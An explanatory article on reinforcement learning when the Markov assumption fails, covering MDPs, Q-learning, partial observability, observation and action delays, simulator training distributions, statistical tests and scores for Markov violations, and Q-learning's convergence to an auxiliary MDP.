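# Reinforcement learning when the Markov assumption fails, and how the simulated training distribution affects robustness

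## What is the Markov assumption, and why does reinforcement learning rely on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Most of its algorithms rely on the Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Real environments often violate this assumption because the data the program receives leave out conditions that affect the outcome of its actions, such as a delay in the motors or the friction of a floor. The algorithms still produce a way of acting, but they fit an average over these hidden conditions, and the training data determine the weights of that average.

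### Agents, rewards and decision processes

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), defines the basic terms in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a *state* $S_t$, which describes the environment, and picks an *action* $A_t$. One step later, it receives a numerical *reward* $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. Some tasks divide naturally into *episodes*, such as plays of a game, and the environment resets after each one. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

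The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. The right-hand form is the most important for what follows because it splits the return into the next reward and the discounted return from the next step on.

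A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states and a function $p(s', r\mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of next state $s'$ and reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its two states are high and low battery charge. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. If it searches on high charge, the charge stays high with some fixed probability and otherwise drops to low. If it searches on low charge, the battery may run out, in which case the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. A short table of these probabilities and rewards describes the whole environment.

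### The Markov property

Let $H_t = (S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, \ldots, S_t)$ be the *history*, the record of everything up to time $t$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the *Markov property* as the equation

$$\Pr(S_{t+1}=s', R_{t+1}=r \mid H_t, A_t=a) = \Pr(S_{t+1}=s', R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s, A_t=a)$$

The forecast from the full history, on the left, must equal the forecast from the current state alone, on the right, for every history that ends in $s$.

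*Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the Markov assumption a "restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". If the can-collecting robot had a real battery, its charge would drain gradually. The robot would be more likely to drop to low charge after four searches than when it had just left the charger, even though the battery would read "high" both times. The two-level reading is not Markov for such a battery, because the number of searches since the last recharge would help predict when the charge will drop. An exact charge reading would come much closer to being Markov, even though the battery would be the same.

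### Where the Bellman equation and Q-learning use the property

The *value* of a state under a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state on. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r\mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

To derive it, we start from $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$ and average over the possible actions, next states and rewards. The brackets then contain the reward plus the discounted return that the agent can expect from $s'$, given that it got there from $s$ by taking action $a$. The Markov property lets us drop that last condition, because the expected return from $s'$ is the same however the agent got there. The single number $v_\pi(s')$ can therefore represent that return. Without the property, each state would need a separate value for each route into it.

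A small example from the textbook illustrates the equation. An agent on a five-by-five grid moves north, south, east or west with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moves from the centre square earn no reward, and its four neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. The average of these values is 0.75, so the value of the centre square is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.7.

The Markov property also permits recursive methods that never store the whole history, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) add that an MDP has at least one optimal policy that chooses actions from the current state alone, without memory or randomness.

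*Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of actions rather than states. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, an estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it makes the update

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\,\big]$$

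where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves from 5 to 5.5.

The Q-learning update depends on the Markov property in two places. First, every visit to the pair $(s,a)$ changes the same number regardless of the earlier history, which is harmless only if that history doesn't affect what follows once $s$ and $a$ are known. Second, the update uses $\max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$ to estimate the return from the next state onward, as the Bellman equation uses $v_\pi(s')$. This estimate ignores how the agent reached the next state, so it can summarise the future only if the earlier history gives no further information about it.

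Sutton and Barto report that, within an MDP, the method's table of estimates converges with probability 1 to the optimal values if every pair keeps being updated and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, stresses that such guarantees depend on the MDP assumption, which is often an idealisation that holds only in simulated environments.

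### Learning from the next estimate or from the whole return

Q-learning is one of a family of methods that update an estimate from a later estimate. The family's name is *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, and its simplest member estimates the value of states under a fixed policy:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

*Monte Carlo* estimation uses the actual return $G_t$ instead of $R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$. It updates its estimates after the episode ends, in effect averaging whole returns.

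Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between TD and Monte Carlo learning with a commuter who leaves the highway expecting another 15 minutes of driving. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck on a narrow road and expects ten more. A TD learner can correct the 15-minute estimate then, because the ten minutes elapsed plus the ten still expected make 20, an error of five. A Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the driver gets home, 23 minutes after leaving the highway, and then corrects for an error of eight.

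*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the choice between whole returns and TD targets as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A whole return is an unbiased sample of the state's value, but it includes the randomness of every step in the episode. A TD target includes only one random reward and one random transition, so it varies much less, but it is biased as long as the estimate of the next state's value is wrong.

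In an MDP the bias fades. With a table of values, a fixed policy and suitable step sizes, TD and Monte Carlo converge to the same estimates. A parameter $\lambda$ defines a range of methods from one-step TD ($\lambda = 0$) to Monte Carlo ($\lambda = 1$). Allen and colleagues state that all these methods share one fixed point in an MDP, but that their fixed points may differ without the Markov property.

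An example from Sutton and Barto with eight recorded episodes shows why. One episode starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward and ends there with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1 and one with 0. Six of the eight visits to B therefore ended with a reward of 1, so the value of B is 3/4. Monte Carlo estimation gives A a value of 0, because the only return that ever followed A was 0. TD learning, run over the same data until its estimates settle, gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B and B is worth 3/4. Sutton and Barto expect the TD estimate to predict new data better, provided the process is Markov.

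The whole argument depends on that condition. Suppose B looks the same however it is reached, but arrivals from A always fail for some unseen reason. Then the correct value of A is 0, and the TD answer will stay at 3/4 even with more data in the same proportions. Sutton and Barto regard Monte Carlo methods as less vulnerable to violations of the Markov property because these methods do not update estimates from the estimates of later states. Monte Carlo methods are still affected, since the value of 3/4 for B averages arrivals from A, which always fail, with other arrivals, which succeed six times in seven.

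### The property belongs to the description

The same system can be Markov under one description and not under another. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, use the video game Pong as an example. A single screen shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction, so two identical screens can lead to different next screens after the same action. The last four screens together reveal the velocity. Hausknecht and Stone report that none of the 49 Atari games in an earlier study had been identified as still hiding important information from an agent that sees the last four screens.

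For a real ball, position and velocity together are only nearly Markov, because spin and wind also bend its path. It is unclear how far a nearly Markov state can be relied on. Sutton and Barto warn that long-term predictions can degrade dramatically when one-step predictions are even slightly inaccurate, and they know of no useful theoretical guarantee for the approximate case.

The full history, by contrast, is always Markov, because if the state *is* $H_t$, the two sides of the defining equation are the same expression. This is not much help by itself, since the history grows at every step and never repeats. A learner that kept a table with one entry per history would update each entry only once and have nothing to average. A designer therefore wants a compact summary of the history. Sutton and Barto's exact requirement is that any two histories with the same summary must also give the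 same probabilities for what the agent sees next, whatever action it takes.

*Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) notes that even deterministic Markov dynamics can look random and non-Markov to an observer who tracks only part of the state. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise places the Markov violation in the sensor readings rather than in the underlying dynamics. In his experiments, the readings carry noise that persists from step to step. The true state and the noise together form a Markov state, but the agent sees only their sum.

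This situation is formally called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP, plus a set of *observations* and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The state is still Markov, but the agent receives only an observation $o$ of it. An MDP is the special case in which observations correspond one to one with states. The agent can act on the current observation alone, which makes its policy *memoryless*, or it can use its history, for instance to maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden state.

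### Simulators and the mix of training conditions

Trial and error on real machines is slow and damages equipment, so developers often train agents in a simulator, a program that computes the consequences of each action. A simulator has settings such as friction, mass and motor delay. A *hidden parameter* is a setting that affects the dynamics but that the agent does not observe, and a *regime* is one combination of hidden parameter values. The *training distribution* gives the probability of each regime during training. The developer chooses it, for example by redrawing the settings at random for each episode (domain randomisation). The *deployment distribution* gives the probability of each regime during deployment, and it may not be known exactly. *Coverage* is the range of regimes to which the training distribution gives a non-negligible probability. Two training distributions can have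 the same coverage but very different weights. For example, a walking robot may meet dry and icy floors equally often in one simulator and in a ratio of nine to one in another.

In a fully observed MDP, those weights do not change the values to be learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long step succeeds with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.2 on ice, and that the state includes the type of floor. If the developer makes ice rarer, the robot collects fewer icy steps and its estimate for ice is noisier, but the true probability is still 0.2. Similarly, the guarantee for Q-learning requires every state-action pair to keep receiving updates, but not in any particular proportions. Coverage still matters, because a robot that never encounters ice learns nothing about it.

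Now remove the floor type from what the robot sees. For an agent with a memoryless policy, the probability of the next observation is

$$\Pr(o'\mid o,a) = \sum_s \Pr(s\mid o)\,\Pr(o'\mid s,a)$$

The environment determines the factor $\Pr(o'\mid s,a)$, but the factor $\Pr(s\mid o)$, the share of each hidden state among the occasions on which the agent sees $o$, depends on how the data were generated. A robot that trains on dry and icy floors equally often learns that a long step at the start of an episode succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If it trains on nine dry floors for every icy one, it learns a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, even though the physics of both floors is unchanged.

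The example also violates the Markov equation, because the robot's past improves the forecast even if the robot sees exactly what it saw before. After one successful long step in the evenly mixed simulator, the floor is dry with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, and the chance that a second long step succeeds rises from 0.55 to about 0.77.

The weights depend on the agent's own policy as well as the developer's choices. Allen and colleagues show that $\Pr(s\mid o)$ varies with the policy, because the policy determines how often each hidden state lies behind a given observation. For example, a robot that takes long steps soon falls on ice, which cuts its icy episodes short. A more cautious policy keeps the robot upright, so it gathers more icy data from the same simulator.

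A variable can be hidden from the learner even when the sensors measure it. Sutton and Barto observe that when a learner's value function cannot depend on some variable, the effect is the same as if the agent could not observe it. A robot that has a friction sensor but whose network does not use the reading also averages over floors with different friction.

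## How do real environments break the assumption, and can the breach be measured?

Friction is one of many quantities that real machines' sensors don't measure. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, consider almost all real systems partially observable. Their examples of hidden variables include wear in motors and joints, residue in pipes and the state of mind of a recommender system's users. They add that these variables can look like different problems in the data. A worn sensor looks like noise, a pump that loses efficiency looks like a change in the dynamics, and small differences between robots look like chance.

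In principle, a designer can restore the Markov property by adding to the state whatever the observation lacks. The table lists the common reasons the property fails, with a real system and an enlarged state for each.

| Cause | Real system | Enlarged state |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | A robot with no sensor for the wear in its joints | The readings plus the wear in each joint |
| Time-correlated sensor noise | A gyroscope whose error drifts slowly | The true motion plus the current error |
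| Delay | A robot vehicle whose brakes respond late | The last observation plus the commands that have not yet taken effect |
| Actuator with internal dynamics | A legged robot with springs between its motors and joints | Joint positions and velocities plus the internal state of motors and springs |
| Coarse discretisation | An insulin controller that receives hourly averages of blood glucose | The exact glucose level and its trend, plus the food and insulin still acting in the body |
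| Other agents that learn | An advertiser that bids against rivals' learning algorithms | The state of the auction plus the current parameters of each rival's algorithm |
| Drifting conditions | A pump that loses efficiency with age | The readings plus the current efficiency and whatever sets its rate of decline |
| Reward that depends on the past | A recommender system whose users respond weeks later | The user's state plus the recommendations that still await a response |

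The agent knows everything in the enlarged state only in the delay case, because it chose the pending commands itself. No sensor measures the gyroscope's error or a rival's parameters, so an agent can at best estimate them from its history.

Some processes cannot be made exactly Markov by adding finitely many variables to the state. *Rough-volatility* models, for example, describe asset prices whose volatility, the typical size of their fluctuations, responds to every past shock. The influence of a shock at time $s$ fades by time $t$ as a power of the elapsed time, in proportion to $(t-s)^{H-1/2}$ with $H$ between 0 and 1/2. A finite set of factors that each decay at their own constant rate produces a finite sum of exponentials, which cannot equal a power law. Adding factors reduces the error over any horizon of practical interest, but an exact match would need infinitely many.

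### Delays and the cost of repairing them

If every observation arrives $d$ steps late, the agent sees $s_{t-d}$ at time $t$. The next observation, $s_{t-d+1}$, depends on the action the agent took $d$ steps ago, not on the one it is about to choose. A delay therefore violates the Markov assumption, as *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out, even if the underlying system is an MDP.

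For example, a cart moves one unit left or right per step along a track, and its position reports arrive three steps late. The latest report puts the cart at position 10. If the last three commands were all "right", the cart is now at 13, and if they were all "left", it is at 7. A memoryless policy has to treat both cases alike, even if the track ends at 14.

The repair is to add the pending commands to the state:

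$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, a_{t-d+1},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1})$$

At each step, the old state and the oldest command in the list determine the probabilities of the newly reported state. That command then drops out, and the latest one joins the end of the list. Given $x_t$, these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so $x_t$ is Markov.

The agent may still be unsure where the cart is. If each "right" command has a 0.1 probability of failing and leaving the cart in place, three commands put it at 13 with probability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and at 12 with probability 0.24. These probabilities over positions are the agent's belief, and *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) defines the reward in the enlarged process as the average reward over that belief.

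*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the proof that the enlarged process is an MDP to 1987 work on delayed actions and 1992 work on delayed observations. The two kinds of delay are equivalent when the delay is constant. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) states that the reformulation preserves the optimal solution, so standard algorithms can run on it unmodified.

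However, the enlarged process has $|S| \times |A|^d$ states, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of original states and actions and $d$ is the delay in steps. With 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, the number of states grows by a factor of $4^5 = 1{,}024$, so a table for a grid of 25 squares needs 25,600 entries per action. At a delay of 10 steps, the factor exceeds a million.

A neural network that takes the commands as inputs does not need a table, and its input grows only in proportion to the delay. For example, a robot with 12 motors and a delay of 5 steps needs 60 more inputs. But long histories can make learning slower and less successful, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), which describes compact learned summaries of the history as an alternative.

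Delays in real networks also vary, so observations may arrive out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the state from step 3 arrives at time 4, but the state from step 2 arrives only at time 5. The agent holds the newer state until it has used the older one. Its enlarged state consists of the latest usable observation and all actions taken since, so its length changes from step to step.

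*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes a simpler option, padding every delay to an assumed maximum, $h$ steps. Each action then takes effect exactly $h$ steps after the agent chooses it, even if it arrives earlier. If no delay exceeds $h$, this gives a constant-delay MDP, but the agent always acts on information as old as it would be under the longest delay.

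Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured how delays affected two algorithms, both strong at the time, in four simulated tasks that ranged from swinging up a pole to making a humanoid walk. They placed a buffer between the agent and the environment that delayed observations or actions by up to 20 steps, or rewards by up to 100. Returns fell as the delays grew. Delayed rewards generally did much less harm than delayed observations or actions. Returns dropped markedly only when rewards were about 100 steps late, although they fell sooner on the humanoid task. A late reward makes it harder to work out which action earned it, but the agent still sees the current state when it acts.

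### Actuators and latency in legged robots

On a physical robot, latency is mixed with other hidden dynamics. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, each driven by a motor through a spring. Standard physics describes the robot's rigid links well, but not what happens between a command and the resulting torque. Several layers of hardware and software delay the signal, a low-level controller alters it, and the joint flexes.

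A year earlier, Tan and colleagues had transferred a walking policy from simulation to a smaller four-legged robot, Minitaur. They built an accurate formula-based model of its motors and randomised the simulated dynamics. Hwangbo and colleagues argue that this was possible because Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, and that no sufficiently accurate model of this kind exists for ANYmal's actuators.

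They instead recorded data on the real robot and trained a neural network to predict the torque that the commands produce. They used this *actuator network* for each joint in the simulator to make the training data resemble what the real robot would experience. The simulator still ran about a thousand times faster than real time. The policy received a history of the robot's states, not only the latest one, which gave it some evidence about the internal state of its motors.

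The trained policy ran on the robot without further adjustment. In a test with 15 random changes of command, its average error in forward and sideways speed was 0.143 metres per second, against 0.231 for the best existing controller. In forward running its average speed was off by 2.2%, about one percentage point more than in simulation. This small difference is evidence that the simulator contained most of what mattered. The comparison with the older controller is weaker evidence, because that controller did not use reinforcement learning and the comparison therefore does not isolate the contribution of the actuator network.

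### A statistical test for the Markov property

Engineers often do not know what their observations leave out. They can still use recorded data to check whether adding earlier observations and actions to the current ones improves predictions of what happens next.

The recorded data has to contain the relevant variation, though. If a robot has only walked on dry floors, its readings may pass the check, because earlier readings add no information about a hidden parameter that never changes. The same readings may be insufficient once some floors are icy.

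Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turned the check into a formal hypothesis test. It uses two predictors. The *forward learner* predicts the next observation from the present observation and action, and the *backward learner* reconstructs the previous observation and action from the present ones. If the process is Markov, the errors of the two predictions are uncorrelated:

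$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(O_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[g(O_{t+1})\mid O_t, A_t]\big)\big(h(O_{t-1},A_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}[h(O_{t-1},A_{t-1})\mid O_t,A_t]\big)\Big] = 0$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are functions that turn the observations and actions into numbers. The first bracket is the error in predicting the future from the present, and the second is the error in inferring the past from the present. For the robot that cannot see the floor type, the two errors tend to have the same sign, and their average product is positive.

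The equation is *doubly robust*, meaning that it holds if either of the two predictors is correct. Moderate errors in both therefore have a limited effect. Shi and colleagues use random forests as predictors, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They compute the average product for 100 random choices of $g$ and $h$ and for several gaps between past and future, and take the largest result. If it exceeds a threshold that Markov data would rarely reach, the test rejects the Markov property. The theory behind the test assumes that the recorded actions came from a fixed policy that used only the current state.

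The test also helps the designer choose how much history to include in the state. The designer starts with one step of data, then tries two, then three, and stops when the test no longer rejects the Markov assumption. If the test still rejects it at a large number of steps, the process is probably a POMDP that no short window of history can make Markov.

Shi and colleagues applied this procedure to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. They divided the data into hourly steps, with average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise as the observation and the insulin dose as the action. With one, two and three hours of data in the state, the p-values were 0, 0 and 0.001, which Markov data would almost never produce. With four hours the p-value was 0.068, and the procedure stopped.

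They then trained policies on three patients' records, estimated the policies' value on the other three, and averaged the estimates over all 20 ways of splitting the group. The average was −90.82 with one hour of data and −52.57 with four, the best of the ten lengths they tried. With only six patients, the small difference between four hours and eight (−54.85) is weak evidence that four is better. The much larger gap between one hour and four is better evidence that the extra history helps. All these values are estimates from records, since no patient received the doses that the policies recommended.

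The choice of four hours is also open to doubt. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the 2020 test sometimes rejects too often, and considers a later test by Zhou and colleagues more reliable. On the same data, the later test gives p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 for two, three and four hours. At a significance level of 0.05, the choice is still four hours. At the original paper's level of 0.01, the search would have stopped no later than three hours.

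Shi and colleagues checked that the method can recognise a POMDP by using a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.7. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations for almost all window lengths up to ten steps. When they added the tiger's true position to the observation, rejections fell to about the rate expected by chance.

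No fixed window is enough in this puzzle, because sounds from before the window always add some evidence. But the agent only needs to track $m$, the number of times it has heard the tiger on the left minus the number of times it has heard it on the right. The odds that the tiger is on the left are $(7/3)^m$, which gives a probability of about 84% at $m = 2$. A process that no fixed window can make Markov can still have a very compact Markov state, which here is the agent's belief about where the tiger is.

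### From a verdict to a score

A hypothesis test can reject the Markov assumption, but it doesn't measure how severe the violation is, and with enough data it can reject because of a trivial one. Researchers have therefore looked for graded measures. Allen and colleagues' lambda discrepancy compares value estimates, while two scores by Naveen Mysore measure how much the past helps to predict observations.

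Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, used PCMCI, a method for finding causal links in time series. It computes *partial correlations*, which measure the linear association between two variables after removing the linear influence of others. In Markov data, no link should remain between a variable and values from two or more steps earlier. The score adds up the links that do remain:

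$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(k-1)\,|\rho_{ijk}|\,(-\ln p_{ijk})}{N^2\sum_{k=2}^{K}(k-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of variables, $\rho_{ijk}$ is the partial correlation between variables $i$ and $j$ at a lag of $k$ steps, and $p_{ijk}$ is its p-value. The numerator sums over only the statistically significant links and gives more weight to stronger links and longer lags. Because p-values shrink as the record gets longer, the score can rise even when the dependence has not changed.

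Mysore tested the score on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). Persistent noise in the readings raised the score and lowered the reward. Removing the pole's angle or angular velocity from the CartPole readings had the same effects, while removing the cart's position made little difference.

Large amounts of independent noise, which is drawn afresh at each step, reduced the reward severely but left the score near zero. Mysore concluded that such noise often leaves the Markov property intact, although his 2026 paper acknowledges that, strictly speaking, it usually does not. Earlier readings help to average out the noise in the current one, so they carry information that the current reading lacks. A score near zero therefore does not prove that the observations are sufficient.

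### The 2026 Markov Violation Score

Mysore's 2026 score no longer relies on linear correlations alone. It works in two stages:

1. A random forest of 200 trees predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Each prediction uses only trees that did not train on that data point. What remains after subtracting the prediction is the *residual*.
2. Two ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty on large coefficients, try to predict the residual. One uses only the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous steps. Both train on the first 70% of the record, and Mysore compares their errors on the last 30%.

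The score is the share of the error that the past removes:

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{present}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{history}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{present}}}$$

MSE stands for mean squared error, and negative scores count as zero. If the error is 2.0 without the past and 1.5 with it, the score is 0.25. The forest comes first because nonlinear Markov dynamics could look like a violation in a purely linear comparison.

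For the main experiment, Mysore added noise $z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$ to every reading, where $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh random number and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the noise persists. He used six values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 in six environments: CartPole, Pendulum, Acrobot and three simulated walking or hopping robots. The learning algorithms PPO and A2C ran in all six environments and SAC ran in four, making 16 pairs of environment and algorithm. Each pair ran with ten random seeds at each noise level, for 960 runs in total.

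In the first phase, the policies trained without noise and Mysore added noise to the recorded data afterwards, so a useful score should rise with $\alpha$. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and $\alpha$, which is 1 if the score always rises with $\alpha$ and −1 if it always falls.

| Environment | Number of readings | PPO | A2C | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | −0.76 | −0.28 | −0.76 |
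| CartPole | 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Acrobot | 6 | −0.50 | −0.47 | – |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.64 | 0.52 | −0.72 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.33 |

The score rose significantly in 7 pairs, fell significantly in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore attributes the falls to the random forest. He argues that in tasks with few readings and very regular motion, the forest fits the noise pattern along with the dynamics, and fits more of the noise as it becomes more dominant. The residuals then no longer contain the signal that the second stage needs.

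This explanation does not fit all the results. CartPole has only four readings and gives positive correlations, while Walker2d has 17 and gives a negative one under SAC. Mysore also computed a simpler score, with no forest, that compares linear forecasts made with and without the past. This score fell as $\alpha$ rose in the same eight pairs, and more steeply in six of them.

Part of the reason may be that more persistent noise does not always make the readings less Markov. A well-trained policy holds the pendulum almost still. If the true reading is constant, the noisy reading is that constant plus $z_t$, and the next value of the noise depends only on the current one. The noisy readings are then exactly Markov for every $\alpha$, so a perfect measure of the violation would always be zero. Therefore, $\alpha$ does not reliably indicate the size of the violation.

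In the second phase, the policies trained with the noise present. The published paper again reports 16 pairs, as does the results table in Mysore's preprint, although one sentence in the preprint gives 15. Reward was significantly lower at $\alpha = 0.9$ than at $\alpha = 0$ in 13 of the 16 pairs. SAC's reward on HalfCheetah fell from 8,920 to −42, and PPO's on CartPole fell from 500 to 53.

It is unclear how much of this loss is due to the noise's persistence because, as Mysore points out, noise with a higher $\alpha$ is also larger overall. At 0.9, its variance is about 5.3 times that at 0. The baseline is also uncertain, since the published version describes $\alpha = 0$ as independent noise and the preprint calls it clean. PPO earned the maximum of 500 on CartPole at this baseline, although independent noise of the same variance had clearly impaired it in the 2025 experiments. A noise-free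 baseline would explain the difference, but the losses would then show only that noise is harmful, not whether its persistence adds to the harm.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that the score can be useful. Mysore set the two velocity readings in CartPole to zero, so the agent saw only the cart's position and the pole's angle. The score rose from 0.00 to 0.42 on data from a trained policy. A standard policy earned an average reward of 43 without the velocities, while a policy that also received the two previous observations earned the full 500. Both policies earned 500 with all four readings, so the extra history did not help there.

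The score without velocities was only 0.002 on data from a random policy, so a designer who measured the violation before training would have missed it. CartPole also suits a short memory, because successive positions reveal the velocity, as in Pong.

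## What does a learner arrive at when its state is not Markov?

Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and sees the same observation at every step. It earns a reward of 1 if its action differs from its previous one and 0 otherwise. The hidden state is the previous action. An agent with one step of memory can alternate between A and B and earn 1 at every step, for a return of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9.

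Now suppose the agent has no memory and uses Q-learning. It explores by picking A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 at every step. On 70% of the occasions when it picks B, its previous action was A, so B earns 0.7 on average. By the same reasoning, A earns 0.3. The next observation is always the same, so each estimate is the action's average reward plus 0.9 times the larger of the two estimates:

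$$Q(B) = 0.7 + 0.9\,Q(B) = 7.0, \qquad Q(A) = 0.3 + 0.9\,Q(B) = 6.6$$

The *greedy policy*, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, plays B at every step. It earns at most 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards. B's average of 0.7 came from steps that followed an A, which the greedy policy never plays. If exploration picks A 30% of the time instead, the two estimates swap and the greedy policy always plays A, even though the environment is the same.

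A memoryless policy that plays A with probability $p$ earns $2p(1-p)$ per step on average. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the best memoryless policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability and has a value of 5. A greedy policy cannot match this value because it always makes the same choice for a given observation.

### The auxiliary MDP

Q-learning settles on definite numbers in this example, although its state is not Markov. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that it does so under quite general conditions. They work with costs, but the theorem reads the same for rewards. Let $r^*(s,a)$ be the long-run average reward on the steps when the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $P^*(s'\mid s,a)$ be the share of those steps that led to $s'$. Here $s$ is whatever the learner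 treats as its state. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The averages $r^*$ and $P^*$ settle to fixed numbers.
2. The agent keeps visiting every state-action pair.
3. The step size for each pair shrinks as one over the number of visits to it.

Tabular Q-learning then converges with probability 1, from any starting estimates, to the solution of

$$Q^*(s,a) = r^*(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^*(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

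This is the equation for the optimal values of an MDP with rewards $r^*$ and transition probabilities $P^*$. This *auxiliary MDP* is built from averages of the data and need not exist in the world. In the alternating example, it has one state and two actions, with rewards 0.7 and 0.3. Always playing B is optimal in the auxiliary MDP, where its value is 7.0. In the real environment, the same policy has a value of only 0.7 if the exploration policy chose the action before it started.

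The proof splits the error $Q_t - Q^*$ into two parts. The first comes from chance differences, on each visit to a pair, between the reward plus the discounted correct value of the next state and the long-run average of that sum. The step sizes make this part a plain average of those differences, and it tends to zero because the averages settle. The second part comes from using the current estimate of the next state's value instead of the correct one. Each update moves this part towards a number no larger than $\gamma$ times the largest current error, apart from a remainder that vanishes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and errors of at most 10, all errors eventually fall to about 9, then to about 8.1, and so on towards zero.

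This argument never uses the Markov property. In an MDP, $r^*$ and $P^*$ are the true average rewards and transition probabilities, so the limit is the true optimal values.

The averages settle if the process is *ergodic*, which here means that its long-run time averages approach fixed values. Some systems in the previous section violate this condition, because the averages keep changing as a pump loses efficiency with age or as rivals keep learning. The agent's own learning can also change the averages. If the agent in the alternating example explored by playing the action it currently preferred most of the time, a long run of Bs would give A the higher reward, and the agent's preference would tend to reverse.

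Kara and Yüksel illustrate the theorem with a machine that sometimes breaks down. A hidden disturbance causes the breakdowns and makes repairs fail while it lasts. It continues from one step to the next with probability 0.6. A repair costs 1, a step with a broken machine costs 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.7. If the state is only the machine's current condition, Q-learning learns to repair the machine whenever it is broken. In simulation, this policy has a total discounted cost of about 1.66.

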